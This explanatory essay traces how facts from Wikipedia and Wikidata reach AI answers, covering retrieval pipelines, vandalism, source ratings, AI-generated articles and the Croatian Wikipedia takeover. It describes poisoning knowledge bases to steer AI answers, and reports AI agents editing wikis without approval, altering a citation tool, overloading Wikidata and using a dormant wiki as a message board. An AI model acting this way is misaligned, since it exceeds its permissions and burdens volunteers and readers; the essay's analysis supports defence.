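# Who controls the facts that AI systems retrieve from open knowledge bases

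## How a fact travels from an open knowledge base to an AI answer

Many AI systems look up facts before they answer a question. They rely heavily on Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia, and Wikidata, a companion database of short structured facts. Both are knowledge bases, meaning maintained collections of facts. Volunteers write them, and almost anyone can edit them, so a voice assistant can repeat an error or a prank from either site.

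Vandalism of a Wikidata entry seems to have reached Siri, Apple's assistant, in the first week of October 2017. iPhone owners who asked Siri for the national anthem of Bulgaria got the answer "Despacito", a pop hit of that year, as Segarra (2017) reported for Fortune on 5 October in *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*. Apple corrected the answer within about a day of the first press reports, according to iDrop News' *Siri Believed Smash-Hit ‘Despacito’ Was Bulgaria’s National Anthem*, and Siri went back to "Mila Rodino", a song from 1885 that has been the anthem since 1964. The cause was not known at the time. iDrop News passed on a theory about leftover results from Microsoft's Bing, which Apple had replaced as Siri's search engine the week before, and also suggested a prank edit to Wikipedia as a possible cause. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates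 and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the error to vandalism of the Wikidata entry for Bulgaria, citing a 2020 book edited by Joseph Reagle and Jackie Koerner. The timing fits, since Apple had only just widened Siri's use of Wikidata in iOS 11. It is still unclear how long Siri had been giving the wrong answer.

### What a Wikidata entry consists of

Wikidata stores facts in a form that makes such a swap easy. Each subject has a page, called an item, with a permanent identifier, a label, a short description and a list of statements. A statement, or triple, links the item to a value through a property, as in "Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino". If an editor replaces Mila Rodino with another song, the record is still well formed. Wikidata has rules for some properties (a territory should normally have one capital), but the software only shows violations to editors as hints and still saves the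 edit.

Besides its three core elements, a statement can have qualifiers, which limit it, and references, which give its source. The anthem statement, for example, could have the qualifier "start time: 1964". Every statement also has a rank, which is normal unless an editor changes it to preferred, for the most current value or the one that best reflects consensus, or to deprecated, for a value known to contain errors. Ranks and qualifiers allow a country's former anthem to stay on record beside the present one without contradicting it.

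An edit is a single action by an editor, such as changing a value. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a revision, the timestamped version of the entry that the software saves each time someone submits an edit. Old revisions stay on file, so another editor can easily undo damage by restoring an earlier version, which is called a revert. The saved revisions also supply much of a fact's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it.

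Vandalism means an edit made in bad faith to damage the content. Researchers can't judge the intent behind millions of edits, so they usually count reverted edits, which includes honest mistakes and leaves out unnoticed vandalism. Patrollers are volunteers who review recent edits and undo the harmful ones, with help from software that scores edits for risk.

### The two sites and the people who run them

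The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts both sites and leaves the writing to the volunteers. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports over 66 million Wikipedia articles in 342 languages in December 2025, around 7 million of them in English. More than 600,000 account holders had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, a little under half of them on the English edition. Edits averaged 5.7 a second in 2024, and approved bots (automated programs) made nearly 40% of them.

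The number of articles in a Wikipedia is a poor guide to how many people check them. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-most articles of any edition but few active editors. It ranks second because of Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson that creates articles automatically.

Wikidata is younger than Wikipedia and has fewer volunteers for its size. It opened in October 2012, and Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association of the Wikimedia movement, does most of the software development. By October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities. A year earlier, Wikimedia Deutschland reported about 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteers contributing each month in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). That is roughly 5,000 entries per active volunteer, compared with about 110 articles per active account on Wikipedia. A Wikidata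 entry is much smaller than an article, but the gap is still very wide. Edits also come faster than on Wikipedia. Cortés and colleagues give a range of 300 to 1,100 a minute from people and bots together, and Trokhymovych and colleagues give an average of about ten a second, too many for patrollers to examine one by one.

Wikipedia and Wikidata also supply data to each other. Wikidata stores the links between versions of an article in different languages and fills in some infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles. An August 2020 estimate found that 62% of articles across all Wikipedias used Wikidata in some way. On the English edition, Wikidata affected the content of the article itself in only about 5% of cases, so the 62% figure overstates how much readers see. Wikidata also takes in structured data from Wikipedia and its sister projects. If a false value is copied from one site to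 the other, a reader who compares the two will find that they agree.

### How retrieval works

A language model that can't look anything up answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with relevant passages from a source before it answers. The developer first splits the source into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors. It then adds the best few to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer, ideally with a link to the source.

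Many systems run an ordinary keyword search alongside the vector search, and then they need a way to merge the two lists. The documentation page for Wikidata's *Vector Database* gives a common one, reciprocal rank fusion, in which an item $d$ collects points from every list $r$ it appears on:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The constant $k$ is typically 60. With that value, an item in tenth place on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029, while an item that tops one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula therefore tends to rank items that both kinds of search return above items that only one returns. Another model can then reorder the results by processing the question and each candidate together.

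All of these steps measure how well a text matches the question, not whether it is true. Someone can exploit this by poisoning a source, which means placing content in it so that an AI system that trains on it or retrieves from it gives a chosen answer.

Knowledge-graph RAG retrieves statements, or chains of them, from a network of linked facts, whereas ordinary RAG retrieves prose. If a user asks for the anthem of the country whose capital is Sofia, the system finds the item for Sofia, follows a link to the item for Bulgaria and reads the anthem there. The Wikidata developers suggest a hybrid in which vector search first finds relevant items and the system then follows the links among them.

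Huaman (2026) observes in *Knowledge Graphs Quality Assessment in the Era of LLMs* that language models increasingly use such graphs as ground truth, and that this makes their answers measurably more accurate. This use requires reliable facts, but anyone can edit the database. If the link from Bulgaria to its anthem is false, every chain of facts that includes that link leads to a wrong answer. A prank may also be harder to notice in a bare triple because there is no surrounding prose that might reveal it.

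### Three routes, at different speeds

Live retrieval is the most direct route. The system reads the current page or statement when a question comes in, or subscribes to a feed of changes. Wikimedia Enterprise, a data service for companies, is beta testing Wikidata feeds that range from a single fact to a real-time stream of updates. Bad edits and their corrections can both reach the system almost immediately this way.

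During Donald Trump's first presidency, vandals kept replacing his portrait on Wikipedia with an obscene picture, which Siri then displayed. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* carries an account by a Wikipedia administrator, TheSandDoctor. For around two hours, three accounts kept adding the picture while other editors removed it, and Siri's answer changed back and forth with the page. Volunteers blocked the accounts. Apple switched Siri to ordinary web results, a decision in which Wikipedia editors had no say.

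A system can look live, though, and still be reading an old copy. Any false text in that copy lasts until the next refresh, however quickly volunteers repair the original. Asked "What is an Indian?", Siri gave a racist answer that apparently came from a Wikipedia edit of 8 June 2017. The answer linked to a blank page, yet users had been getting it for two months when BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* traced it to a cached copy. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022) reports a similar case, based on one blogger's observation of one page. Someone defaced the article on the Black Tom explosion of 1916 at 00:13 on 20 February 2022, and the page was clean again by 00:19, but the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant were still showing the defaced text on 4 March.

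Training is the slowest route. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, which Wikimedia periodically publishes as full copies called dumps. Crawlers also collect the pages directly. Seets and colleagues report that crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors accounted for more than 88 billion page views in 2025. An edit enters the training data only if it is on the page when the copy is made, and it reaches users when the model is released, often many months later. If an editor reverts a false edit one minute after the copy is made, the correction has to wait until the developer trains on newer data, unless a retrieval step supplies the right fact in the meantime.

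One edit usually counts for less in training than in retrieval. The Wikidata developers point out that language models favour information that recurs across many sources, while Wikidata records each statement only once. A single false triple about Bulgaria has to compete in training with everything else written about the country, but in retrieval it may be the only information the model receives on the subject. The developers offer this as a reason to use their service, because contributors "will have a stronger impact on generative AI", but vandals will too.

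Derived databases are the third route and the hardest to observe. A company merges Wikipedia, Wikidata and many other sources into its own database and answers from that. The best-known example is Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact panels in search results and many of Google Assistant's spoken answers. Google launched it in 2012 and reported in May 2020 that it held over 500 billion facts about five billion entities.

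Freebase, an open database that Google had bought, was one of the Knowledge Graph's early sources. The Signpost (2015), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that Freebase had a reputation as the weak link in the supply chain, because specialists in search engine optimisation could manipulate the Knowledge Graph through it. In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata and move the content there. Whether people can manipulate the Knowledge Graph through Wikidata instead depends on how Google checks the data it takes in, and Google has published no documentation of how it implements the Knowledge Graph.

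The company therefore controls how quickly this route works. Google has said that many errors disappear automatically when the underlying web content changes and its systems refresh their data, so the timing depends on Google's refresh schedule. The anthem case suggests that a company takes about a day once it is embarrassed into acting.

### Wikidata's own service for AI systems

Wikidata has had its own retrieval service, the Wikidata Embedding Project, since October 2025. Wikimedia Deutschland developed it over the preceding year with Jina AI, which supplies the embedding model, and DataStax, which supplies the vector database. Wikimedia Deutschland presented it as a way to support alternatives to the big technology companies, free and open to any developer.

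The project writes out each item as text before it makes the vectors. The entry for the novelist Douglas Adams becomes his name, a description, his aliases and then a list of attributes: occupation, notable works, date and place of birth, with qualifiers in brackets. Long entries get several vectors, each covering some of the statements.

In mid-2026 the service was still an alpha release. It covered about 30 million items with at least one Wikipedia article, roughly a quarter of Wikidata. It launched in English, French and Arabic, and the developers added German in February 2026. They reorganised the storage by language in April, but the vectors still came from a September 2024 dump.

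This conflicts with the launch statement, which promised data that is "always up to date", unless the application takes an extra step. In the workflow the developers recommend, the vector search only identifies relevant items, and the application then fetches their current statements from Wikidata. A stale index might still miss a new item, but the application would not return an old anthem as the current one. An application that answers from the published copy of the data would use Bulgaria's data from September 2024. The developers describe the search results as starting points for further investigation and advise against using them as direct answers.

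A second component lets AI agents look up facts themselves. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Wikidata's *MCP* page lists six tools. For the anthem question, a model would search for the item Bulgaria, search for the property "anthem", and then retrieve that property's values for Bulgaria. Two of the tools return statements. One gives a quick overview without qualifiers, references or deprecated values, and the other gives the full record for a single property, so how much of the provenance the model sees depends on which tool it uses. The remaining tools trace how Wikidata classifies an item and run queries in SPARQL, the database's query language. According to Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, the summary of a 2026 conference session, language models often write syntactically correct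 SPARQL without knowledge of how Wikidata arranges its facts, which is why the search comes first.

### Four views of who is in control

There are four competing views of who controls the facts that arrive by these routes. Defenders of open editing say the volunteer community does, because public edit histories and many watchers let it find and undo bad edits. Others say organised groups gain control wherever they achieve governance capture, which means taking over a community's rules and offices for their own ends. Some of Wikipedia's critics say its established editors already slant it and a rival should replace it. Others say the companies have control whatever the volunteers write, because the companies choose the sources, decide when to refresh their copies and determine what the user sees.

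Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether patrollers and their software catch false edits, and do so before the edits are copied. The case for relying on the community depends on both, while cases like Black Tom, which was repaired in minutes but served for days, support those who look to the companies. Another question is whether a copied false entry changes what a model says or is outweighed by the other text the model has processed. When a chatbot repeats propaganda, someone may have planted it, or the question may have fallen into a data void, a subject with so few reliable sources that poor ones rank high. In a data void, better sources would help more than better policing. People also disagree about whether stricter editing rules would prevent enough harm to justify losing the contributors they put off.

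## The view that an open community governs and repairs itself

Defenders of open editing accept that false edits will get into Wikipedia. They argue that volunteers can find and undo these edits in public, and that nobody can stop them from doing so. Anyone can read an article's revision history or object to a change on its talk page, which is a public forum for discussing the article, and no owner or founder has the last word on the text. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, defends the site this way, as do the Wikimedia Foundation and many of the volunteers.

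Wikipedia usually keeps a record of arguments over a fact, including the rejected versions. Private databases have no equivalent. A reader who spots a mistake in one of Google's fact panels can report it, but can't look up who approved the fact or whether anyone has disputed it before.

The case also depends on how much work repairs take. For most of Wikipedia's history, undoing a prank took less work than making one, so a fairly small number of patrollers could keep up with a much larger number of vandals. That holds only for damage a patroller recognises at a glance. To check a fluent paragraph with a plausible reference, someone has to find the reference and read it, and a language model can now write such paragraphs faster than anyone can check them.

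### What may go into an article

English Wikipedia's basic rule is that readers must be able to check every piece of information against a reliable published source. Under the April 2024 wording of its verifiability policy, even an editor who is certain of a fact can't add it until someone else has published it. An older version of the policy page summed this up as "verifiability, not truth".

Wikipedia's rule that facts must be verifiable in published sources helps anonymous editors settle arguments. Two editors who disagree about a battle can't test each other's expertise, but they can both check the book that one of them has cited. The rule also leads Wikipedia to repeat the mistakes of the publishers its editors trust, so those publishers have some control over its facts too.

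On Wikipedia, anyone who adds or restores a claim must cite a source that directly contains it. After that, anyone who removes the claim must name a specific fault, such as an unreliable source or one that doesn't contain the claim. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. Wikipedia articles and websites that copy them don't count as sources, because otherwise editors could cite a copy of an error as evidence for it.

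Articles must also be neutral, which means representing the views found in reliable sources in rough proportion to their prominence. They may leave out views that only a tiny minority holds. Where sources disagree, the article should say who holds which view. The sources themselves can be biased, since editors only have to summarise them fairly. Editors can leave out even a true and well-sourced detail if they agree that it adds nothing, and anyone who wants to include it has to win consensus, meaning general agreement among those who take part in the discussion.

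Wikidata is looser. A statement there can have a reference, but the software will save it without one.

### How editors rate sources

English Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same newspapers, so in 2018 they started a list of "perennial sources" that records how earlier discussions ended. The list uses five main ratings.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Examples |
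|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Has a reputation for fact-checking; normal use | The New York Times, The Daily Telegraph |
| Marginally reliable | No consensus, or the answer depends on the context | China Daily, National Review |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid; never use for claims about living people | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial facts about the source itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats, The Epoch Times |
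| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to the site, usually because of persistent spam | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

A source's rating begins with a question on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum where editors compare a publisher's record with the sourcing rules. To deprecate a source, they normally hold a request for comment, a formal discussion that is open to the whole community and often runs for a month. An editor who took no part then judges which arguments the policies support and writes up the result. The list of rated sources links to that discussion. Afterwards the software warns anyone who tries to cite the source, and volunteers start replacing the citations already in articles.

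The community banned its first source, the British tabloid the Daily Mail, in February 2017, before the list existed. Supporters of the ban cited the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking and fabrication. Others objected that it was reliable on some subjects, and an editorial in The Times suggested that the community's editors just disliked the paper's opinions. The community discussed the ban again in 2018 and kept it.

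Ratings can also vary by date and subject. Editors rate articles from the technology site CNET as reliable if they were published before October 2020, when the site changed owners, and as unreliable from November 2022, when it began to publish error-filled articles written by AI. In 2024 about 120 editors spent two months discussing the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but reliable on other subjects, including hate groups in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how the community classifies sources.

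The ratings change articles. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, found that the median lifespan of a citation on the English edition fell by more than two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. Critics on the American right call the list a political blacklist. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, who is more sympathetic, argues that the ratings helped turn Wikipedia firmly against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and that editors who favoured fringe views became discontented and left.

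All of this applies only to the English Wikipedia. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English editors have deprecated. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union unit that tracks Russian disinformation, reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. An AI system that retrieves passages in several languages therefore draws on text that passed quite different checks.

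### One disputed edit

Suppose an editor writes in a mayor's article that she took money from a builder, and cites a poorly rated tabloid. Another editor removes the sentence at once. A "citation needed" tag is enough for most weak claims, but the policy requires editors to remove badly sourced, contentious claims about living people immediately.

The first editor then restores the sentence with a citation to a reputable local newspaper. The remover now has to explain what is wrong with the sentence, so they read the article and find that it reports only that a rival accused the mayor. On the talk page, the remover proposes "a rival accused the mayor of taking money, which she denies". If the first editor won't accept this, either of them can ask for opinions at a noticeboard or open a request for comment. Evidence matters more than numbers in these discussions, so one account that quotes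 the newspaper accurately may count for more than ten that write "keep it".

Meanwhile the two editors may keep reverting each other. Administrators normally block an editor who reverts the same page more than three times within 24 hours, which stops the account from editing for a time. They can also protect the page. The mildest form keeps out unregistered and very new users, a stronger one admits only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits, and full protection lets only administrators change the text.

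Administrators are volunteers too. Other editors choose them, by public discussion or secret ballot, and they get tools to block accounts and to protect or delete pages. They have no extra say over what an article contains, and they are not supposed to use the tools in a dispute of their own. The Arbitration Committee, which the editors elect, ranks above them. It rules on conduct and can ban someone from a whole subject, but it doesn't decide whether a disputed claim in an article is true.

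No person or body has the job of deciding what is true. That protects articles from a single powerful editor, but it favours people with the time to keep arguing. Settling a dispute through a request for comment can also take weeks, and an AI system that reads the page during that time gets whichever version is up.

The procedure also depends on officeholders being independent of each other. Each language edition chooses its own officeholders, and in a small edition a few allies can fill most of the offices, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia.

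### Jimmy Wales and the "Gaza genocide" article

If anyone could overrule the process on the English edition, it would probably be Wales, a founder and member of the Foundation's board. In November 2025 he asked for a change to one of the edition's most bitterly disputed articles.

Editors had retitled the article "Gaza genocide" in 2024, and Common Dreams reports that heated edit wars followed. By late 2025 its opening stated as fact that Israel was carrying out the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". On 2 November Wales asked on the talk page for the article to begin by saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide. According to Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025), he said the existing text violated the neutrality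 policy and needed immediate correction, and he called the point "non-negotiable". The next day he told CNN that it was one of the worst Wikipedia entries he had seen in a long time.

The other editors did not give way. One told him to "show your homework and argue your position", and added that Wales "is just an editor. No offense." In *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, Wilmot (2026) quotes the reply and confirms that Wales has no special editing powers. She explains that editors were angry partly because they had already spent a huge amount of time weighing the evidence. Six weeks later, Wales was still complaining. GZERO Media (2025) reported on 16 December that the page remained closed to edits and, by his account, still presented the claim as fact.

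Both sides appealed to the same neutrality policy. Wales relied on its requirement that contested claims be attributed. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that in November he called the claim of genocide "highly contested". He later told GZERO Media that Wikipedia should take a side only when there is near-unanimity. The case for the existing wording relies on proportion. Al Jazeera noted that the United Nations, human rights organisations and scholars had called the assault genocide, and if the best sources mostly agree, an opening that gives government denials equal weight misrepresents them. The dispute is thus partly about whether a government's statement should count for as much as a scholar's study, which the policy doesn't settle by itself.

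Outsiders also applied pressure. CAIR's *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), an open letter from an American Muslim civil rights group, urged the board and the editors to "reject and block" the intervention by Wales and Sanger, who had also criticised the article. Common Dreams reports that two Republicans in the House of Representatives had opened an investigation to identify the anonymous editors behind material critical of Israel. Such an investigation could deter people from editing even if the rules stayed the same.

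The case is good evidence that a founder can't simply order a change. It is weaker evidence that all editors have equal influence, because few of them could start such a dispute with one comment. Pirate Wires, an outlet critical of Wikipedia, quotes an unnamed editor who described the reaction as "pandemonium". The case also doesn't show whether the article was neutral. Protection preserves whatever text is there when an administrator applies it, and for at least part of those weeks a chatbot that consulted the page would have found the version Wales objected to.

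### Text written by language models

Language models take away much of the advantage in time and effort that patrollers used to have. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated how much generated text was getting into new articles by running two detectors on recent pages. They set each detector to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the generation of OpenAI models behind the original ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. If false alarms stayed at about 1%, at least 4% of the new English articles were generated. The true share was probably higher, since detectors also miss some generated text, and it may have changed substantially since 2024.

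Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, found a similar figure for its own participants, who have more guidance than most newcomers. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its review of 2025, reports that a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, just under 6%. The organisation concluded that editors should never paste chatbot output into an article. Its follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still named verifiability as a central concern after the first half of 2026. It treats a detector's flag as a reason to check the text more closely, not as proof.

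The volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup, which began in 2023, work in much the same way. They used to look mainly for stock phrases, but now they also go through an editor's history and open the cited sources (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*). 林's account draws on an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum interview with the project's co-founder, Ellia Lebleu, who describes articles that cite real sources for claims those sources don't make. For example, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works that were off the subject, and the French one was about a different species. One volunteer has built a tool that compares claims with their sources, but Lebleu warns that it makes mistakes too.

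When the volunteers find a bad passage, they check the same person's other additions, since there is often more. The project's guide advises them to talk to the editor first and explain the rules. Difficult cases go to a public noticeboard for AI misuse.

Editors have also changed the rules twice in under a year. Deleting an article normally involves a week of discussion, but in August 2025 editors of the English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete an article without discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that editors need to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people can generate it. Typical signs are a chatbot's message to its user left in the text, or references to works that don't exist. A high score from an AI detector is not enough,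 because people sometimes write in the same style as a model, and detectors both miss generated text and flag human writing.

In March 2026 English Wikipedia editors went further and prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and translating articles from other Wikipedias. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim in its headline as a "purely human-written corpus". Wales supports keeping models out of the articles. He told the news agency AFP in June that newer models make things up less often but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

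A ban on generated text in articles does not cover generated text in their sources, where the verifiability rule may be most vulnerable. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. Wikimedia and Next together found that Wikipedia cited 2,187 of them in more than 30,000 references and footnotes, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Not every one of those references supports a false claim, but editors accept a citation because they assume that somebody at the publication checked the facts, and on many of these sites perhaps nobody did. Because models train on Wikipedia, some of the generated text may also derive from it, and an article could then cite a paraphrase of itself.

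### AI agents as editors

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can edit Wikipedia directly. Wikipedia allows automated editing, and bots already make a large share of its edits, but a bot's operator must first disclose it and get the community's approval.

An agent with the username TomWikiAssist had no such approval when it wrote and submitted articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Editors blocked it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent then published blog posts complaining about the ban. In one, it argued that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Citing verifiable sources would not satisfy the purpose of the approval rule, which is to make sure a person answers for the account and the bot works properly before it edits thousands of pages. The agent's owner called the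 ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to identify him. He also admitted that he "might have suggested" the blog posts, according to Gizmodo, so the complaints are poor evidence of what agents do unprompted.

In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation announced on 5 October 2026 that it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers". Almost all were tests, mostly on sandbox pages, where anyone can practise editing. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation called those edits potentially malicious. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not respond to questions from Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia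 Foundation*.

The agents caused more visible trouble by reading than by editing. They made millions of automated requests, mainly to Wikidata and to Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of those requests went to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people and programs search the database. The Foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to the service's partial outage in May.

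The episode partly supports the open model. As far as anyone knows, no false fact reached an article, and because the wikis record every edit, the Foundation could publish a list of the ones it had found. But the ordinary checks do not seem to have prompted the investigation, which the Foundation began only after reports of rogue agents on other organisations' sites. The Foundation expressed concern about how much work the investigation had taken. It warned that agents might in future make "misleading edits at scale", which its security staff and the volunteers would have to find and undo.

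### The supply of attentive volunteers

Defenders of the open model concede that it needs enough attentive volunteers. In *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation compares these volunteers to an immune system adapting to a new challenge. One reviewer in the same article writes that reviewers are "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another that the false claims and invented references take up a great deal of experienced editors' time. Those editors also close discussions, answer questions at the noticeboards and check sources, so they have less time for other repairs.

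The ability to restore old versions of a wiki is of little use until somebody checks its pages. DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, can be edited by anyone, as Wikipedia can, but it was largely dormant. Fortune (2026), citing independent researchers, reports that OpenAI agents used it as a message board for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits. Moderators began deleting the pages in June.

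The English Wikipedia is far better staffed than that, but its capacity doesn't carry over to other projects. According to Lin's report on AI Cleanup, the Chinese Wikipedia has set up similar maintenance projects, but some of their pages were still placeholders in October 2026. Wikidata has roughly 5,000 entries for every active volunteer, so a false statement may stay up because nobody has opened the page.

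## The view that organised groups can capture the sources

Reverting works against edits that somebody notices and objects to. People who worry about organised influence argue that a patient group can get round it by making small, polite, sourced changes that give a patroller no reason to act, or by gaining the positions that let them settle disputes and reverting everybody else. Other campaigns, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, publish their own websites and hope that AI systems will use them, but a slanted Wikipedia article also benefits from Wikipedia's reputation.

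The longer a false edit survives in a knowledge base, the more likely AI companies are to copy it. Suppose a company copies Wikipedia once a month. A false edit that survives for ten minutes has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being copied. One that survives for three years will be in all 36 copies made in that time, and live retrieval can fetch it at any point in between. A group that wants to influence AI answers therefore has reason to prefer a modest change that lasts to a dramatic one that is soon removed.

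Governance capture also makes the record of vandalism unreliable. On a captured wiki, the reverted edits that studies count as vandalism include corrections. Software trained on this record would flag people for making accurate edits.

### How a small group took over the Croatian Wikipedia

The best-documented case is the Croatian Wikipedia, which a few administrators ran from at least 2011 to 2020. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how this happened. The edition opened in 2003, but its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second set of administrators took their place. A founder of the Serbian edition told the researchers that the new leader cared more about the cohesion of an inner circle than about the encyclopedia. Bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators, and for a time this leader was practically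 the only active one, so newcomers could rise only through personal ties.

A second administrator then built up "a personality cult", according to one interviewee, a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all the language editions). The steward said this administrator set up private Discord and Telegram channels and used them to install friendly administrators and two checkusers. Checkusers can see technical data about accounts, such as IP addresses, which wikis use to discover that several accounts belong to one person. One of the two checkusers eventually fabricated such data to fend off accusations.

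Once the group held these posts, it had little need to hide its edits. Its members agreed on their positions in private and presented them to everyone else as settled. They used fake accounts, known as sockpuppets, to rig administrator elections. An administrator blocked one editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's additions on LGBT subjects were repeatedly removed over technicalities of language or style. The Wikimedia Foundation later described the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

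The group rewrote history, especially of the Second World War. The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and ran a camp at Jasenovac. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' low death tolls the same weight as historians' work. The administrators also played down United Nations war crimes convictions of Croatians who had fought in the wars of the 1990s, according to Smallbones (2021) in *Croatian Wikipedia*.

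An assistant that used this edition to answer in Croatian would have found nothing unusual about the Jasenovac article, because it cited sources, had the administrators' support and stayed up for years.

The group kept control through years of complaints and press coverage. Editors began complaining around 2007. In 2013 a Facebook page drew attention to the bias, the American news site Daily Dot devoted an article to it, and editors opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where the Wikimedia projects discuss their common business. In 2018 Balkan Insight, a regional news outlet, reported on the Jasenovac article.

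Its rule ended mainly because of volunteers. A separate request for comment on the conduct of the leading administrator, known as Kubura, led to a ban from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020. One participant told Smallbones that Kubura had an "army of socks", or fake accounts. These probably helped the case against him, because editors who spoke no Croatian could judge that evidence without settling a dispute about Croatian history. Many of the other administrators also lost their posts.

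The Foundation published a report by an anonymous outside expert in June 2021, after the takeover had ended. The expert found that the request-for-comment system had failed and that editors had no adequate alternative. He recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with its sister editions and consider merging with them, and he warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". In 2022 one editor told Kharazian and colleagues that "you can actually work now" on the Croatian Wikipedia. But a newer administrator still spent much of their time dealing with vandalism, and the edition's blocking policy was still a draft that October.

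Volunteers repaired the edition with the help of its public history, as defenders of open editing can fairly point out. But that history had been public for the whole decade. The critics had lacked someone outside the local offices with both the authority and the will to act.

### Why the sister editions seemed to escape

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are mutually intelligible, and each has its own Wikipedia. A fourth edition, in Serbo-Croatian, serves speakers of all three. The Foundation's report partly blamed this division, because it had let editors sort themselves by political outlook. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the division can't be the whole explanation, since only one of the four editions was completely taken over.

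They interviewed 15 people in 2022: five from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian, five who worked across many projects and one English Wikipedia editor. They propose that capture becomes likely when an edition is valuable to control, its offices were closed to newcomers early on, and it relies on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The table shows their findings alongside the size of each edition. Figures for editors and readers' devices are monthly averages since 2016.

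| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices | Valuable target | Early access to offices | Formal rules | Taken over by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | Yes | Closed | Weak | Yes |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | Yes | Open | Strong | No |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | Less so | Not compared | Not compared | No |
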